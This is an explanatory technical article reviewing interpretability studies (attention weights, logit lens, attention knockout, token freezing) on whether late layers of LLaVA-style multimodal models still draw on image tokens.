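# Whether late layers of multimodal language models still use image-token information

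## How image information travels through a LLaVA-style model

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text and answers in text. One widespread design is named after LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). A separate network turns the image into a few hundred vectors, called image tokens, and the language model processes them in the same layers as the words of the prompt. When the question is short, the image tokens make up most of the input and account for most of the computation, so it matters whether the later layers still need them.

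The evidence conflicts on whether late layers still use image-token information. *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* (2024) reported results comparable to the full model after deleting every image token about halfway through LLaVA-1.5-7B. When Luo, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied the same deletion to the same model in *Attend, Transform, or Silence*, it lost most of its score on a benchmark for reading text in images. Differences in tasks and models explain some of the disagreement. Some also arises because "still use" can mean several things, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the model works.

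### From picture to image tokens

The running example is LLaVA-1.5-7B. Liu, Li and colleagues built the LLaVA-1.5 models from a vision encoder, a projector and a language model called Vicuna (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

The vision encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. It divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. Inside the encoder, every patch can exchange information with every other patch, so the vector for a patch of car door also carries some information about the street around it, and repainting the car can change the vectors for distant patches. The encoder has 24 layers, and LLaVA-1.5 uses the output of the second-to-last layer, as *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) notes.

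The projector then maps each of the 576 vectors into the space Vicuna uses to represent words. The original LLaVA used a single matrix for this. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network, whose output vectors have 4,096 numbers each, the same length as Vicuna's word vectors. From here on, the language model applies the same weights to image tokens and words. The number of image tokens can vary between models with this design. According to *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), the successor LLaVA-1.6-7B accepts larger images and typically produces between 576 and 2,304 image tokens.

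### Inside the decoder

Vicuna-7B is a decoder, a language model that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has 32 layers. At each position in the input sequence it keeps a vector, the running state, and each layer adds two updates to it. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write this as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

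where h(i, l) is the state at position i after layer l, a is the attention update and f is the feed-forward update. The state after "layer 0" is simply the input vector: a projected image patch or a word embedding.

To compute the attention update, layer l multiplies each position's state after layer l−1 by three weight matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the keys at the positions i can access, and converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values at those positions and multiplies it by another matrix to get the update. The layer does this in 32 parallel heads, each with its own weight matrices. One position "reads" or "attends to" another when the other position's value enters the weighted sum.

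The feed-forward update is a small network that takes only the state at position i as input. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step omitted from the equation, also uses only that state. After layer 32, the model multiplies the state at the last position by an output matrix to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

"Late layers" here means roughly the last third of the decoder, which means layers 22 to 32 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layers 28 to 40 of 40 in LLaVA-1.5-13B. A layer number means little without the total, because layer 18 is the last layer of PaliGemma-3B, a smaller model from Google, but a middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Papers also differ on whether they count layers from 0 or 1, so a one-layer difference between two papers may only reflect their numbering.

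### The causal mask and the order of image and question

A decoder has to predict the next token without access to it, so a causal mask restricts attention. Before attention scores are converted to weights, the mask sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Each position can therefore attend only to itself and earlier positions.

The order of the input therefore matters. In LLaVA-1.5, a system prompt comes first (a few fixed sentences about how an assistant should behave), then the 576 image tokens, then the user's question. An image token can attend to the system prompt and the image tokens before it, but not to the question. The question tokens can attend to the whole image. Luo and colleagues point out that the last prompt position, from which the model predicts the first answer token, is the first position that can combine the image with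 the complete question.

The image tokens go through exactly the same states in all 32 layers whatever the user asks, because no information about the question can reach them. For example, their states are identical whether the user asks for the colour of the car in a street scene or how many people are crossing. The model therefore has to select the information a question needs at the text positions, whose queries depend on the question, and not through the late layers' processing of the image tokens.

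This conclusion depends on whether the image comes before the question, however. Liu and colleagues trained the original LLaVA with the image placed at random before or after the first question, and when the question comes first, the image tokens can attend to it. Researchers who test these models mostly put the image first, and the arguments below assume that order.

The causal mask prevents image tokens from attending to the question that follows them. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, relaxed the mask just enough to let image tokens attend to the later text. The score on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, rose from 32.0 to 38.5, and the score on the similar OCR-VQA rose from 22.5 to 23.0. This suggests that the restriction makes the model somewhat worse at reading text in images. It is hard to say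 how much worse, because the starting TextVQA score of 32.0 is far below the 58.2 that Liu and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the gain may not carry over to a set-up that performs normally.

### Processing the prompt and generating the answer

The decoder runs in two phases. In the first, usually called prefill, it processes all prompt positions in parallel, one layer at a time, and stores the key and value computed for each position in each layer. It then predicts the first answer token from the final state at the last prompt position.

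In the second phase, that token joins the sequence as a new text position, and the decoder computes its 32 layers for this position only. In each layer, attention compares the new position's queries with the stored keys and uses the stored values to update the position's state. The model predicts the next token from the final state and repeats the process until the answer ends.

The decoder computes the image tokens once, during prefill. When generation starts, only their stored keys and values remain, one pair for each of 576 tokens at each of 32 layers, or 18,432 pairs. If a researcher deletes an image token partway through prefill, its pairs for the remaining layers are never computed, and no later step can recover them. *Why and When Visual Token Pruning Fails?* (2026) makes this point about methods that discard image tokens to save time. Studying short answers also differs from studying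 long ones, because the model chooses a one-token answer from the state at the last prompt position alone, but when it writes a paragraph of description, it can read the stored image tokens again at each of perhaps a hundred steps.

### Two structural facts

Take the image token for the car door and consider its state after some layer l. How can this vector still influence the answer?

An image token's state after layer l can affect the answer only through the keys and values that image tokens supply in layers l+1 to L, the last layer. Attention is, as Zhang and colleagues stress, the only module that connects positions, so the feed-forward update at a text position uses only that position's own state. Layer l+1 turns the image token's state into a key and a value, which text positions can attend to. It also updates the state at the image token's own position, and the updated state supplies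 the key and value for layer l+2, and so on up to layer L. Image tokens later in the sequence can pick up some of the state's content along the way, but that content, too, can reach text positions only through image tokens' keys and values.

This makes a complete test possible. If every text position is blocked from reading image tokens in layers l+1 to L, no image-token state after layer l can influence the answer. Blocking only the last prompt position is not enough, because information can still move from an image token to a question word and from there to the last prompt position.

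Once image information has moved into the text tokens, it can travel between text positions without any help from the image tokens. By layer 20 of 32, for example, the hidden state of the question word "car" may already contain the colour red. *What's in the Image?* (2024) tested this by cutting off the generated tokens from the image tokens in all layers. The model still named prominent objects and got basic spatial relations right, because the prompt text had absorbed that information. A model can therefore depend on the image for its whole answer without needing the image tokens in its late layers.

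The second structural fact is that the image-token states produced by the last layer (l = L) don't affect the answer. No later layer attends to them, and the output matrix uses only the state at the position that predicts the next token. In a 32-layer model, layer 32 computes its keys and values from the states after layer 31, so replacing all 576 of its image-token outputs with noise would leave the answer exactly the same.

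Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA only to predict the assistant's answers, so those outputs at image positions had no training target either. Training shaped the feed-forward weights of layer 32 to prepare the next token at text positions, but the layer applies the same weights to image tokens. It would not be surprising if this changed the image tokens a lot without the change meaning anything.

Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, measured how far each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B moves the image tokens. They found little movement from layer 5 to layer 28 and a surge in layers 30 to 32, and they concluded that the model connects vision to language at the very end. That conclusion is doubtful, because the size of a change does not show whether text positions read it. Layer 32 is the last layer, so its changes to the image tokens cannot affect the answer. Text positions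 could read a change made in layer 31 through the keys and values of layer 32, and a change made in layer 30 through those of layers 31 and 32.

The same reasoning applies to measurements that support the opposite conclusion. Luo and colleagues estimate how much each layer's change to the image tokens shifts the final state at the last prompt position, and find that this influence declines in the late layers. Some decline is inevitable because text positions have fewer remaining layers in which to read a later change. For layer 32, the influence must be exactly zero in any model of this design.

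### Three things that "still use" can mean

Someone who claims that the late layers still use image tokens may have any of three questions in mind.

Tests that inspect the activations will nearly always find image information in the late image-token states, because each layer adds to the running state and information stays there unless a later update cancels it. These tests include comparing the states for two different images, training a classifier on them, and applying the logit lens, which shows the words an intermediate state is closest to. Image tokens also change fairly little. *LatentLens* (2026) compared states inside the decoder with the vectors that had entered it and found similarities often above 0.8 for image tokens through the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. If changing a car in the image from red to blue shifts the image-token states at layer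 28 of 32, that is evidence only that the states contain image information, not that the model uses it.

We can test whether text positions read the image tokens in late layers by blocking their access to those tokens. Attention knockout masks the attention from text positions to image tokens in chosen layers, while withdrawal deletes all image tokens after a chosen layer.

Freezing the image tokens at their states from an earlier layer shows whether their later updates matter, because text positions can still attend to the frozen states.

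Reading image tokens is different from updating them. A text position at layer 30 might read from an image token only information that the token already held at layer 15. Deleting the image tokens would then damage the answer, but freezing them would not. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, ran both kinds of test and found roughly this pattern for image captions. The captions kept their meaning when the image tokens came from an earlier layer, but they approached the quality of the full model only when the image tokens stayed in the sequence until the later layers. The researchers therefore warn against treating image tokens as redundant just because tokens from different layers are interchangeable.

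An update to an image token can affect the answer only if some text position attends to that token afterwards. So if freezing the image tokens at layer 24 of 32 changes the answer, text positions must be attending to them in later layers. If freezing them doesn't change the answer, text positions may still be attending to them.

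## What attention weights and activations show, and why they do not settle the question

The easiest way to study the late layers is to record the model's attention weights and activations during a normal run. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these recordings. The attention weights suggest that text positions almost stop attending to image tokens after the first few layers. But the image tokens' activations contain recognisable descriptions of the picture nearly to the end of the decoder.

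### Attention to image tokens drops early

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argued early on, in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, that deep layers make little use of image tokens. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-and-text prompts and recorded what share of each generated token's attention went to the system prompt, the image tokens, the user's question and the answer so far. They called the first 2 layers shallow and the other 30 deep.

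In the deep layers, 85% of the attention went to the system prompt, which is the same for every image. An average image token received 0.21% as much attention as an average system-prompt token, compared with 50% in the first two layers. Chen and colleagues suggested that the early layers collect the relevant image information in a few "anchor" tokens outside the image, and that the deep layers attend to those tokens instead. They therefore proposed FastV, a pruning method that ranks image tokens by the attention they receive at one layer and deletes the lowest-ranked ones from later layers. Deleting half of the image tokens after layer 2 of 32 lowered the average score on four benchmarks from 69.8 to 69.7.

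That result is only weak evidence that the deep layers make little use of image tokens, because the other 288 remained available in all 30 of those layers and neighbouring patches hold much of the same information. Keeping a random half worked nearly as well as choosing the half by attention, with a score of 99.5 instead of 100.1 on the captioning benchmark Nocaps. When Chen and colleagues deleted 90% of the image tokens after layer 2, the score fell from 99.8 to 72.1 on Nocaps and from 67.9 to 43.7 on Flickr30k, another captioning benchmark. So the deep layers need more than a few dozen image tokens to describe a picture well, however small the attention weights are. The experiment doesn't show which of the 30 layers need them.

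Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, traced the decline layer by layer, using 500 examples from LLaVA-1.5's training data. In the 7B model, the share of attention that text positions gave to all image tokens together fell from 0.68 at layer 0 to 0.07 at layer 4, and settled near 0.04 after layer 18. (They number the 32 layers from 0 to 31.)

Chen and colleagues' figures imply a similar total. In *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, Yin, Si and Wang count 35 system-prompt tokens in the input of LLaVA-1.5-7B. If those 35 tokens take 85% of the attention and each image token gets 0.21% as much as a system-prompt token, the 576 image tokens together get about 3%. Both measurements show a small share, and the disagreement is about what that means.

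Yin and colleagues tried to improve on the raw weights. For each pair of positions in each layer they computed

importance = | Σ over heads of A × ∂L/∂A |

where A is the attention weight and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on the correct answer. The product is a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight dropped to zero. On this measure, image tokens mainly pass information to the question in layers 1 to 3 of 32, while in layers 8 to 16 they mainly exchange information among themselves. The researchers concluded that the model moves most of the image information into the question early and then consolidates the rest within the image tokens. They put the importance of image tokens at only 0.03% of that of instruction tokens.

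Image tokens are the picture's only route into the decoder, so when a question can't be answered without the picture, the correct answer depends entirely on them. The 0.03% figure is therefore not their share of the answer. It is an average per token, which makes a source with 576 tokens look weaker than it is. The formula also sums the heads before taking the absolute value, so a head that raises the loss can cancel one that lowers it. Layers 8 to 16 of 32 are deep only compared with the first few, and they end well before the last third of the decoder.

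Yin and colleagues found that in the deeper layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking attention among image tokens disturbed the predictions more than blocking attention from the question to the image. This may even count against the view that text positions no longer use image tokens in those layers. They report the ratio of the two effects, so both could be small. But even a small effect from blocking attention among image tokens would mean that text positions still use them, because that attention can change the answer only if a text position attends to the image tokens in a later layer.

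### Image tokens change slowly

Liu and Wu also measured the cosine similarity between each image token's state at one layer and its state at the next. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity stayed above 0.92 throughout the 7B model, and they concluded that "deep-layer updates of vision tokens approach a no-op".

Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.92 still differ by 40% of their length, since √(2 − 2 × 0.92) = 0.4. Most layers may change the tokens less than this, but small changes can accumulate over a dozen layers. An attention head converts the 4,096 numbers of a token's state into a key and a value of 128 numbers each, and an update that barely turns the whole vector could still change the key or value a lot.

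Even if the image tokens stopped changing at layer 18, text positions could still use them in every later layer. High similarity between layers is a reason to suspect that late updates to the image tokens are unnecessary, but not that text positions have stopped using them.

Liu and Wu's third measurement uses the logit lens. They decoded every intermediate state into probabilities over the vocabulary and tracked how quickly these approached those at the last layer. In the 7B model, image tokens completed half of this transition by layer 22 of 32 and text positions by layer 23. In the 13B model, image tokens reached the halfway point by layer 33 of 40 and text positions by layer 26. Whatever the transition measures, the image tokens' lag in the larger model fits poorly with the idea that they settle first.

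It is also unclear why the transition should matter for image tokens, since their last-layer outputs do not affect the answer. An image token's state may already contain everything the text positions need, even if it is still far from the last-layer output.

These measurements led Liu and Wu to redesign the model. In their version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, text positions cannot access image tokens in layers 18 to 30 but can again in the last layer, 31. A newly trained layer prepares the image tokens for layer 31, and all the other weights are unchanged. The redesigned model averaged about 0.66 on six benchmarks, as did the original. This is better evidence than the recordings, because it shows that the model can be made to work without image tokens in 13 of its last 14 layers. But the new layer may have learned to supply information that text positions would otherwise have taken from the image tokens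 in those 13 layers. In the 13B version, text positions gave 0.388 of their last-layer attention to image tokens, compared with 0.219 in the original model, so the redesigned model seems to compensate in part for the access it lost in earlier layers.

### Late image tokens contain readable content

The case for the other side starts with what researchers can decode from image tokens. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They chose 170 photographs with one large object and measured, at each layer, the share of the image tokens covering the object whose closest word was its name. The peak share for each photograph averaged 23.7%. The peak came on average at layer 25.7 of 33 (counting the input), within the last third of the decoder.

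Some of the decoded words were more specific than the object's name. For example, image tokens on a patterned sweater yielded fragments of "sweater" and "diamond". The result was weaker in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from Alibaba. In its best layer, which was on average layer 25.1 out of 29, 6.5% of the image tokens matched the object's name.

*LatentLens* found much more readable content with a different method. The logit lens compares a state with single words in the model's output matrix. The researchers instead ran about three million short captions through the language model, stored the states of the caption words at several layers, and found the stored states closest to each image token. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five closest words fitted the marked part of the image. An average of 68% of image tokens passed this test across 15 models and all the layers examined, compared with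 24% with the logit lens.

On average, the judge accepted between 55% and 62% of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. It is somewhat lenient, since it also accepted about 12% of the image tokens from a model whose projector had barely begun training. However, it agreed reasonably well with human annotators, and most trained models scored far above 12%.

In the last third of the decoder, text positions give image tokens only a few percent of their attention on average, yet many of those tokens contain information that could help answer a question. Neither fact establishes whether the model uses that information.

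### A small weight can matter and a large one may not

In one head, the contribution of the image tokens to the update at text position i is

Σ over image tokens j of α(i, j) × W × v(j)

where α(i, j) is the attention weight, v(j) is the value at image token j and W is the head's output matrix. The weight is only one factor in this product. Suppose a head gives 85% of its attention to the system prompt, where the weighted values average out to a vector of length 0.1, and 4% to image tokens, where they average out to a vector of length 5. The system prompt then contributes 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085 and the image tokens contribute 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, so the image has more than twice the effect before the output matrix is applied. These numbers are invented, but a record of attention weights alone could not rule them out. The direction of the contribution matters as well, because a small push towards "red"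 can decide the answer when "red" and "blue" are nearly tied.

Attention can also go to positions that contain little useful information. A head's attention weights must add up to one even when no position is relevant, and trained language models tend to put the surplus on a few positions called attention sinks, often at the start of the input. The system prompt in LLaVA-1.5 appears to contain some. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first half of this prompt, which contains no information about the picture, the Nocaps score collapsed to 17.5, and the model no longer produced valid answers on two other benchmarks. The 85% of attention that goes to the system prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt has taken over the image tokens' role.

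Averages can also hide strong attention to the image. If one of the 32 heads in a layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave all its attention to the image and the other 31 gave none, the layer average would be about 0.03, close to the level Liu and Wu found after layer 18. In the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-13B, they found that the average share of attention going to image tokens was 0.219, but the most attentive head gave them about 0.80. A single number per layer also averages over all the text positions, though only a few of them may gather the information for the answer.

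Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, compared attention weights with the effect of removing heads' access to the image. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph in one word, and used 200 photographs for which the model had answered correctly. To cut off a head's access, they replaced the keys and values it received from the image tokens with average ones.

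Cutting off one head at a time had little effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in 80% of cases, perhaps because other heads compensated. Kim and colleagues therefore cut off many different combinations of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

predicted score of the correct word = b + Σ over heads of θ(h) × x(h)

Here x(h) is 1 if head h still has access to the image and 0 if it doesn't, b is a constant, and θ(h) is the estimated contribution of that head. In every model, the fit explained more than 77% of the variation on average.

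A head's contribution did not correlate significantly with its attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attended strongly to image tokens but contributed little, while the important heads were generally in the middle to later layers. So for this task, the curve that falls from 0.68 to 0.04 is a poor guide to where the model takes information from the image. The result also fits poorly with Yin and colleagues' claim that most of the transfer happens in layers 1 to 3, although they used different questions and a different way of cutting the connection.

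Kim and colleagues also confirmed that a few text positions can account for most of the model's use of the image. They kept only the most important heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B and let just three text positions read the image: two fragments of the word "ASSISTANT" at the end of the prompt, and the colon after it. This preserved 97.7% of the correct word's score. Averaging over about 20 text positions would have diluted the contribution of these three.

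Kim and colleagues then applied the same method to individual image tokens in the LLaVA models. Here attention correlated better with a token's estimated contribution, at 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and so accounted for about half of the variation. This may explain why attention-based pruning often works. But many of the most attended image tokens did not matter, while a few background tokens did contribute. Some of the highly attended tokens that did not matter were probably attention sinks, and others may have held information that did not help name the object.

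The study covers one easy task. Other tasks, such as reading a sign or comparing two objects, could depend on other heads and tokens, so the study is limited evidence about where models use image information in general. But attention weights failed as a measure of use even on this simple task, so they need separate support before anyone relies on them for harder ones.

### Readable content may simply have stayed there

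Each layer only adds to a token's state, so the projected image patch is still part of an image token's state at layer 30. A researcher may therefore be able to decode the patch's content there, even if no text position has taken information from the token since layer 10.

The results of *LatentLens* support this explanation. The image tokens were already readable at layer 0, before the language model had processed them. In nine of the 15 models, the researchers trained only the projector and left the text-trained language model unchanged. In almost all of these models, between 60% and 85% of image tokens were readable at every layer examined. Late layers that were never trained on images could hardly have learned to maintain image tokens for later use, so the content most likely stayed readable because nothing removed it.

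This explanation works less well for Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images. The similarity between an image token's state and its input fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the 28 layers. With a change that large, the layers must have transformed or rebuilt the information rather than only carrying the input forward. This does not show whether any text position reads the result. Even large updates can come too late to affect the answer, as illustrated by the surge that Mann and colleagues reported in the last layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

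The rise in readable words that Neo and colleagues observed is also ambiguous. The logit lens uses the output matrix, which fits states near the end of the decoder better than earlier ones. *LatentLens* found plenty of content in early layers where the logit lens found little, so part of the rise may come from the logit lens itself. The logit lens can also pick up the language model's next-word predictions. For an image token that covered the printed word "couch", it returned "potato", a plausible continuation.

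Neo and colleagues found that in a photograph of apples, some background tokens decoded to number words that might have been a count of the fruit. When they replaced those tokens with an average token at the input, the model's description stayed the same and the number words still appeared in the later layers. Because the words were still there, the unchanged description doesn't prove that the text positions ignored them. The result does suggest that the language model can produce readable words at an image position without getting them from that part of the picture. To get evidence that the model reads image tokens, Neo and colleagues had to block attention to them.

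Failure to decode something is also inconclusive. With the same image tokens, the logit lens gave 24% and *LatentLens* 68%, so a researcher with only the logit lens would have missed most of the content. If neither method recovers the colour of a car from the state at layer 28 of 32, an attention head in layer 29 might still extract it, because the head has its own key and value matrices and the information does not have to resemble a word.

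## Blocking attention from image tokens to text, layer by layer

Attention knockout can test whether a model needs its late layers to read the image, which recordings cannot show. A researcher blocks the attention links between certain positions in certain layers, and if the answer gets worse, the model probably needed those links.

Three studies have applied this method in detail to LLaVA-style models, and all three found that most of the information transfer from image tokens to text happens before the last third of the decoder. They differ on which text positions receive this information and on whether the late layers contribute a little or almost nothing.

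### How attention knockout works

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, developed the method for text-only models. The idea of blocking attention comes from genetics, where biologists disable a gene to find out what it does. They gave two older language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the next word should be "Apple") to find the layers in which information about the subject, Beats Music, moves to the last position.

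The intervention extends the causal mask. If M(p, q) is the value that the mask adds to the score position p gives to position q, the extended mask is:

M(p, q) = −∞ if q > p, or if p is in T and q is in S

M(p, q) = 0 otherwise

The new mask stops positions in the target set T from attending to positions in the source set S. To block attention from the question to the image in LLaVA-1.5, the researcher sets S to the positions of the 576 image tokens and T to the positions of the question tokens. The mask applies to every head in the chosen layers, and the remaining attention weights increase so that they still sum to one.

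Anyone repeating these experiments should check the order of the indices, because the formula that Zhang and colleagues print reverses the two sets relative to their own causal mask. Taken literally, the formula would stop image tokens from attending to the question, which the causal mask already does, so nothing would change. Their description and results fit the version above.

For short answers, the usual measure is the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer:

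change = 100 × (p₂ − p₁) / p₁

where p₁ is the probability in a normal run and p₂ the probability with the mask. If "red" falls from 0.90 to 0.63, the change is −30%. Some researchers instead count how many answers stay correct.

The researcher also has to choose which layers to block. Blocking attention in one layer often shows little, because the same information may already have moved in an earlier one. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked attention in a sliding window of neighbouring layers, nine of the 48 in GPT-2 and five of the 28 in GPT-J. When they hid the subject from the last position in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right word fell by up to 60%.

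The alternative to blocking a window of layers is cumulative blocking, which blocks every layer from a chosen layer l to the last. This is closer to the question about late layers because it tests whether the model can do without attention from image tokens to text from layer l onwards, whereas a window leaves that attention open in all the other layers. When cumulative blocking covers all image tokens and all text positions, it has the same effect on the answer as deleting the image tokens at layer l.

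### Short questions: the image reaches the answer through the question

Zhang and colleagues applied windowed blocking to four models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and a LLaVA model built on Llama 3. They used six types of question from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, each answered in a word or short phrase. Three types offer two options, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" The others ask what two objects have in common, whether certain objects are present, or which part of the image something is in. Each type had between 570 and 1,000 questions, and the researchers analysed only those the model had answered correctly.

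The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, and use windows of nine layers. Blocking attention from the question positions to the image tokens lowered the probability of the answer when the window was at either of two depths. In windows around layers 0 to 4, the probability fell by about 60% on average. A second drop, around layer 10, averaged about 21% for four of the question types and was smaller for comparisons and for questions about whether objects are present.

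To find out what information moves at each depth, Zhang and colleagues separated the image tokens that cover objects named in the question from the other image tokens. Hiding the other tokens accounted for most of the early drop, and hiding the object tokens accounted for most of the drop around layer 10. They concluded that the question positions first receive general information about the picture and then information about the relevant object. The experiment shows which image tokens matter at each depth but not what the question positions receive from them, so "general information" is a plausible interpretation rather than a measured result.

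Information then moves from the question to the last prompt position. Blocking this link lowered the probability by up to about 30% for questions that offer two attributes, such as wood or metal, and by less for the other types. The effect came mainly from the middle layers. Hiding the image tokens from the last prompt position had almost no effect, except for a slight drop for questions about where something was in the image.

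The answer became less likely when Zhang and colleagues stopped the last prompt position from attending to the correct option, and more likely when they blocked its attention to the wrong one. For questions about attributes and categories, much more of the information that moved around layer 10 went to the correct option than to the wrong one. So for the wooden door, the model seems to mark the word "wood" in the question as matching the picture, and the last prompt position then takes the answer from that word.

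The researchers also applied the logit lens to the last prompt position. Around the middle of the 13B model, the probability of the lower-case answer rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question type. Later layers replaced "wood", for example, with "Wood". For these questions, much of what the late layers do to the answer seems to be changing its form. The Llama 3 model showed no lower-case stage. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because it first produces a line break, which calls for a capital letter.

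The order of events was similar in the other three models, which all have 32 layers, and on two datasets whose questions require outside knowledge, but the effects differed in size. For questions about attributes with two options, hiding the image from the question lowered the probability by at most about 20% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with about 70% in the 13B model. In the Llama 3 model the two drops merged into one, and the same order was visible only in the comparison between object tokens and other image tokens.

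### Descriptions: the second half of the decoder is hardly needed

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel studied longer answers in *What's in the Image?* They had InternVL2-76B, an open model with an 80-layer decoder, describe 80 photographs from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. They repeated the main experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

To compare a description with the original one, GPT-4 listed the physical objects in both. Precision is the share of objects in the new description that the original also mentions, and recall is the share of the original objects that the new description still mentions. The F1 score combines the two:

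F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a photograph of a cat in a bathroom sink, the original description mentioned seven objects by GPT-4's count. With part of its access to the image blocked, the model mentioned only the cat and the sink, so precision was 1, recall was 2/7, and F1 was 0.44. Human raters agreed with GPT-4 about 96% of the time on whether a description contained an object. But GPT-4's object lists vary enough between comparisons that the average F1 levels off at about 0.8, even when the mask hardly changes the description.

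Kaduri and colleagues blocked the generated words from attending to the image tokens in all layers, so that image information could reach those words only through the prompt, and F1 fell to 0.4. When they instead blocked the prompt from attending to the image tokens and let the generated words attend to them in every layer, F1 fell to 0. They took this as confirmation that the prompt positions hold a compressed description of the image that the model needs to answer.

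The second result is less clear than the score suggests. For some photographs the model responded that it could not describe images, and for one it kept repeating "I'm sorry". A model that had lost only some visual details would more likely give a vague description. The refusals suggest that the prompt positions no longer indicated that an image was present, and the repetition suggests that the mask put the model into a state that did not occur in training. Neither failure shows how much detail the prompt positions normally hold.

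Kaduri and colleagues tested how much image information the prompt positions hold. They had the model process an image with the prompt "describe the image", then discarded the image tokens' stored keys and values but kept the prompt's, and asked yes-or-no questions from the MME benchmark. Accuracy averaged 61%, compared with 85% for the full model. On questions about colour it was 47%, no better than guessing, but it rose to 80% when they also kept the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention. The prompt positions apparently held the gist of the scene but not the colours of particular objects. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the question was already in the prompt, so its tokens could collect the specific detail it asked about.

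The cumulative tests are the most relevant to the late layers. In InternVL2-76B, blocking from layer 40 of 80 onwards hardly affected F1, whether the researchers blocked the prompt, the generated words or both. Starting the block earlier, between layers 20 and 40, reduced F1 steeply. When the researchers instead allowed text positions to attend to image tokens only in layers 20 to 40, F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81 in all three set-ups, close to the ceiling. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the most important layers covered a larger share of the model, from 4 to 20 of 32.

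This is good evidence that InternVL2-76B can list the objects in a photograph without reading image tokens in the second half of its decoder. The evidence doesn't cover the objects' colours, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to ignore attributes, so F1 would not have changed even if late blocking had made the model describe every red car as blue.

### Naming an object: the last position reads the image directly

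Neo and colleagues wanted to know whether the last position in LLaVA-1.5 takes an object's identity directly from the image tokens that cover the object. They asked the model questions about 100 hand-picked photographs, such as "What is on the bed?", began its answer with "It is a", and checked the next token.

They therefore hid those tokens from the last position only, first in several windows of layers and then in all layers. They repeated the test while also hiding a border one or two tokens wide around the object, because neighbouring image tokens may contain information about it. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that remained correct.

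| Image tokens hidden from the last position | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and one-token border | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and two-token border | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Everything except object and one-token border | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

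Hiding the object and its border had the largest effect in layers 15 to 24 of 32, where the model lost 18% to 20% of its correct answers. It still lost 9% to 11% with layers 21 to 31 blocked. The last position therefore gets some information directly from the image tokens fairly deep in the model. Neo and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaVA-Phi-3, a smaller model, using a sliding window of ten layers.

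When Neo and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the object's image tokens and a one-token border in every layer, the model lost only 33% of its correct answers. On the same questions, it lost 87% when they replaced those tokens with an average token before the first layer. So more than half of the correct answers depended on these image tokens but did not need the last position to attend to them directly. In those cases, the information must have travelled through other text positions or other image tokens.

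The table covers 100 questions, so the difference between 0.82 for layers 15 to 24 and 0.89 for layers 21 to 31 is about seven questions, which is too small to support a fine distinction. The two windows also share layers 21 to 24, so both would show a loss if the last position gets information about the object mainly in those layers. The experiment doesn't show whether it gets any from layer 25 onward.

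### How far the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is only about which layers count as "middle". Kaduri and colleagues use the term for layers 20 to 40 of InternVL2-76B, which are a quarter to half of the way through the decoder. Neo and colleagues' most important window, layers 15 to 24 of 32, runs from about half to three quarters of the way through. Describing both results as "the middle layers" makes them sound like the same finding, although the two ranges hardly overlap.

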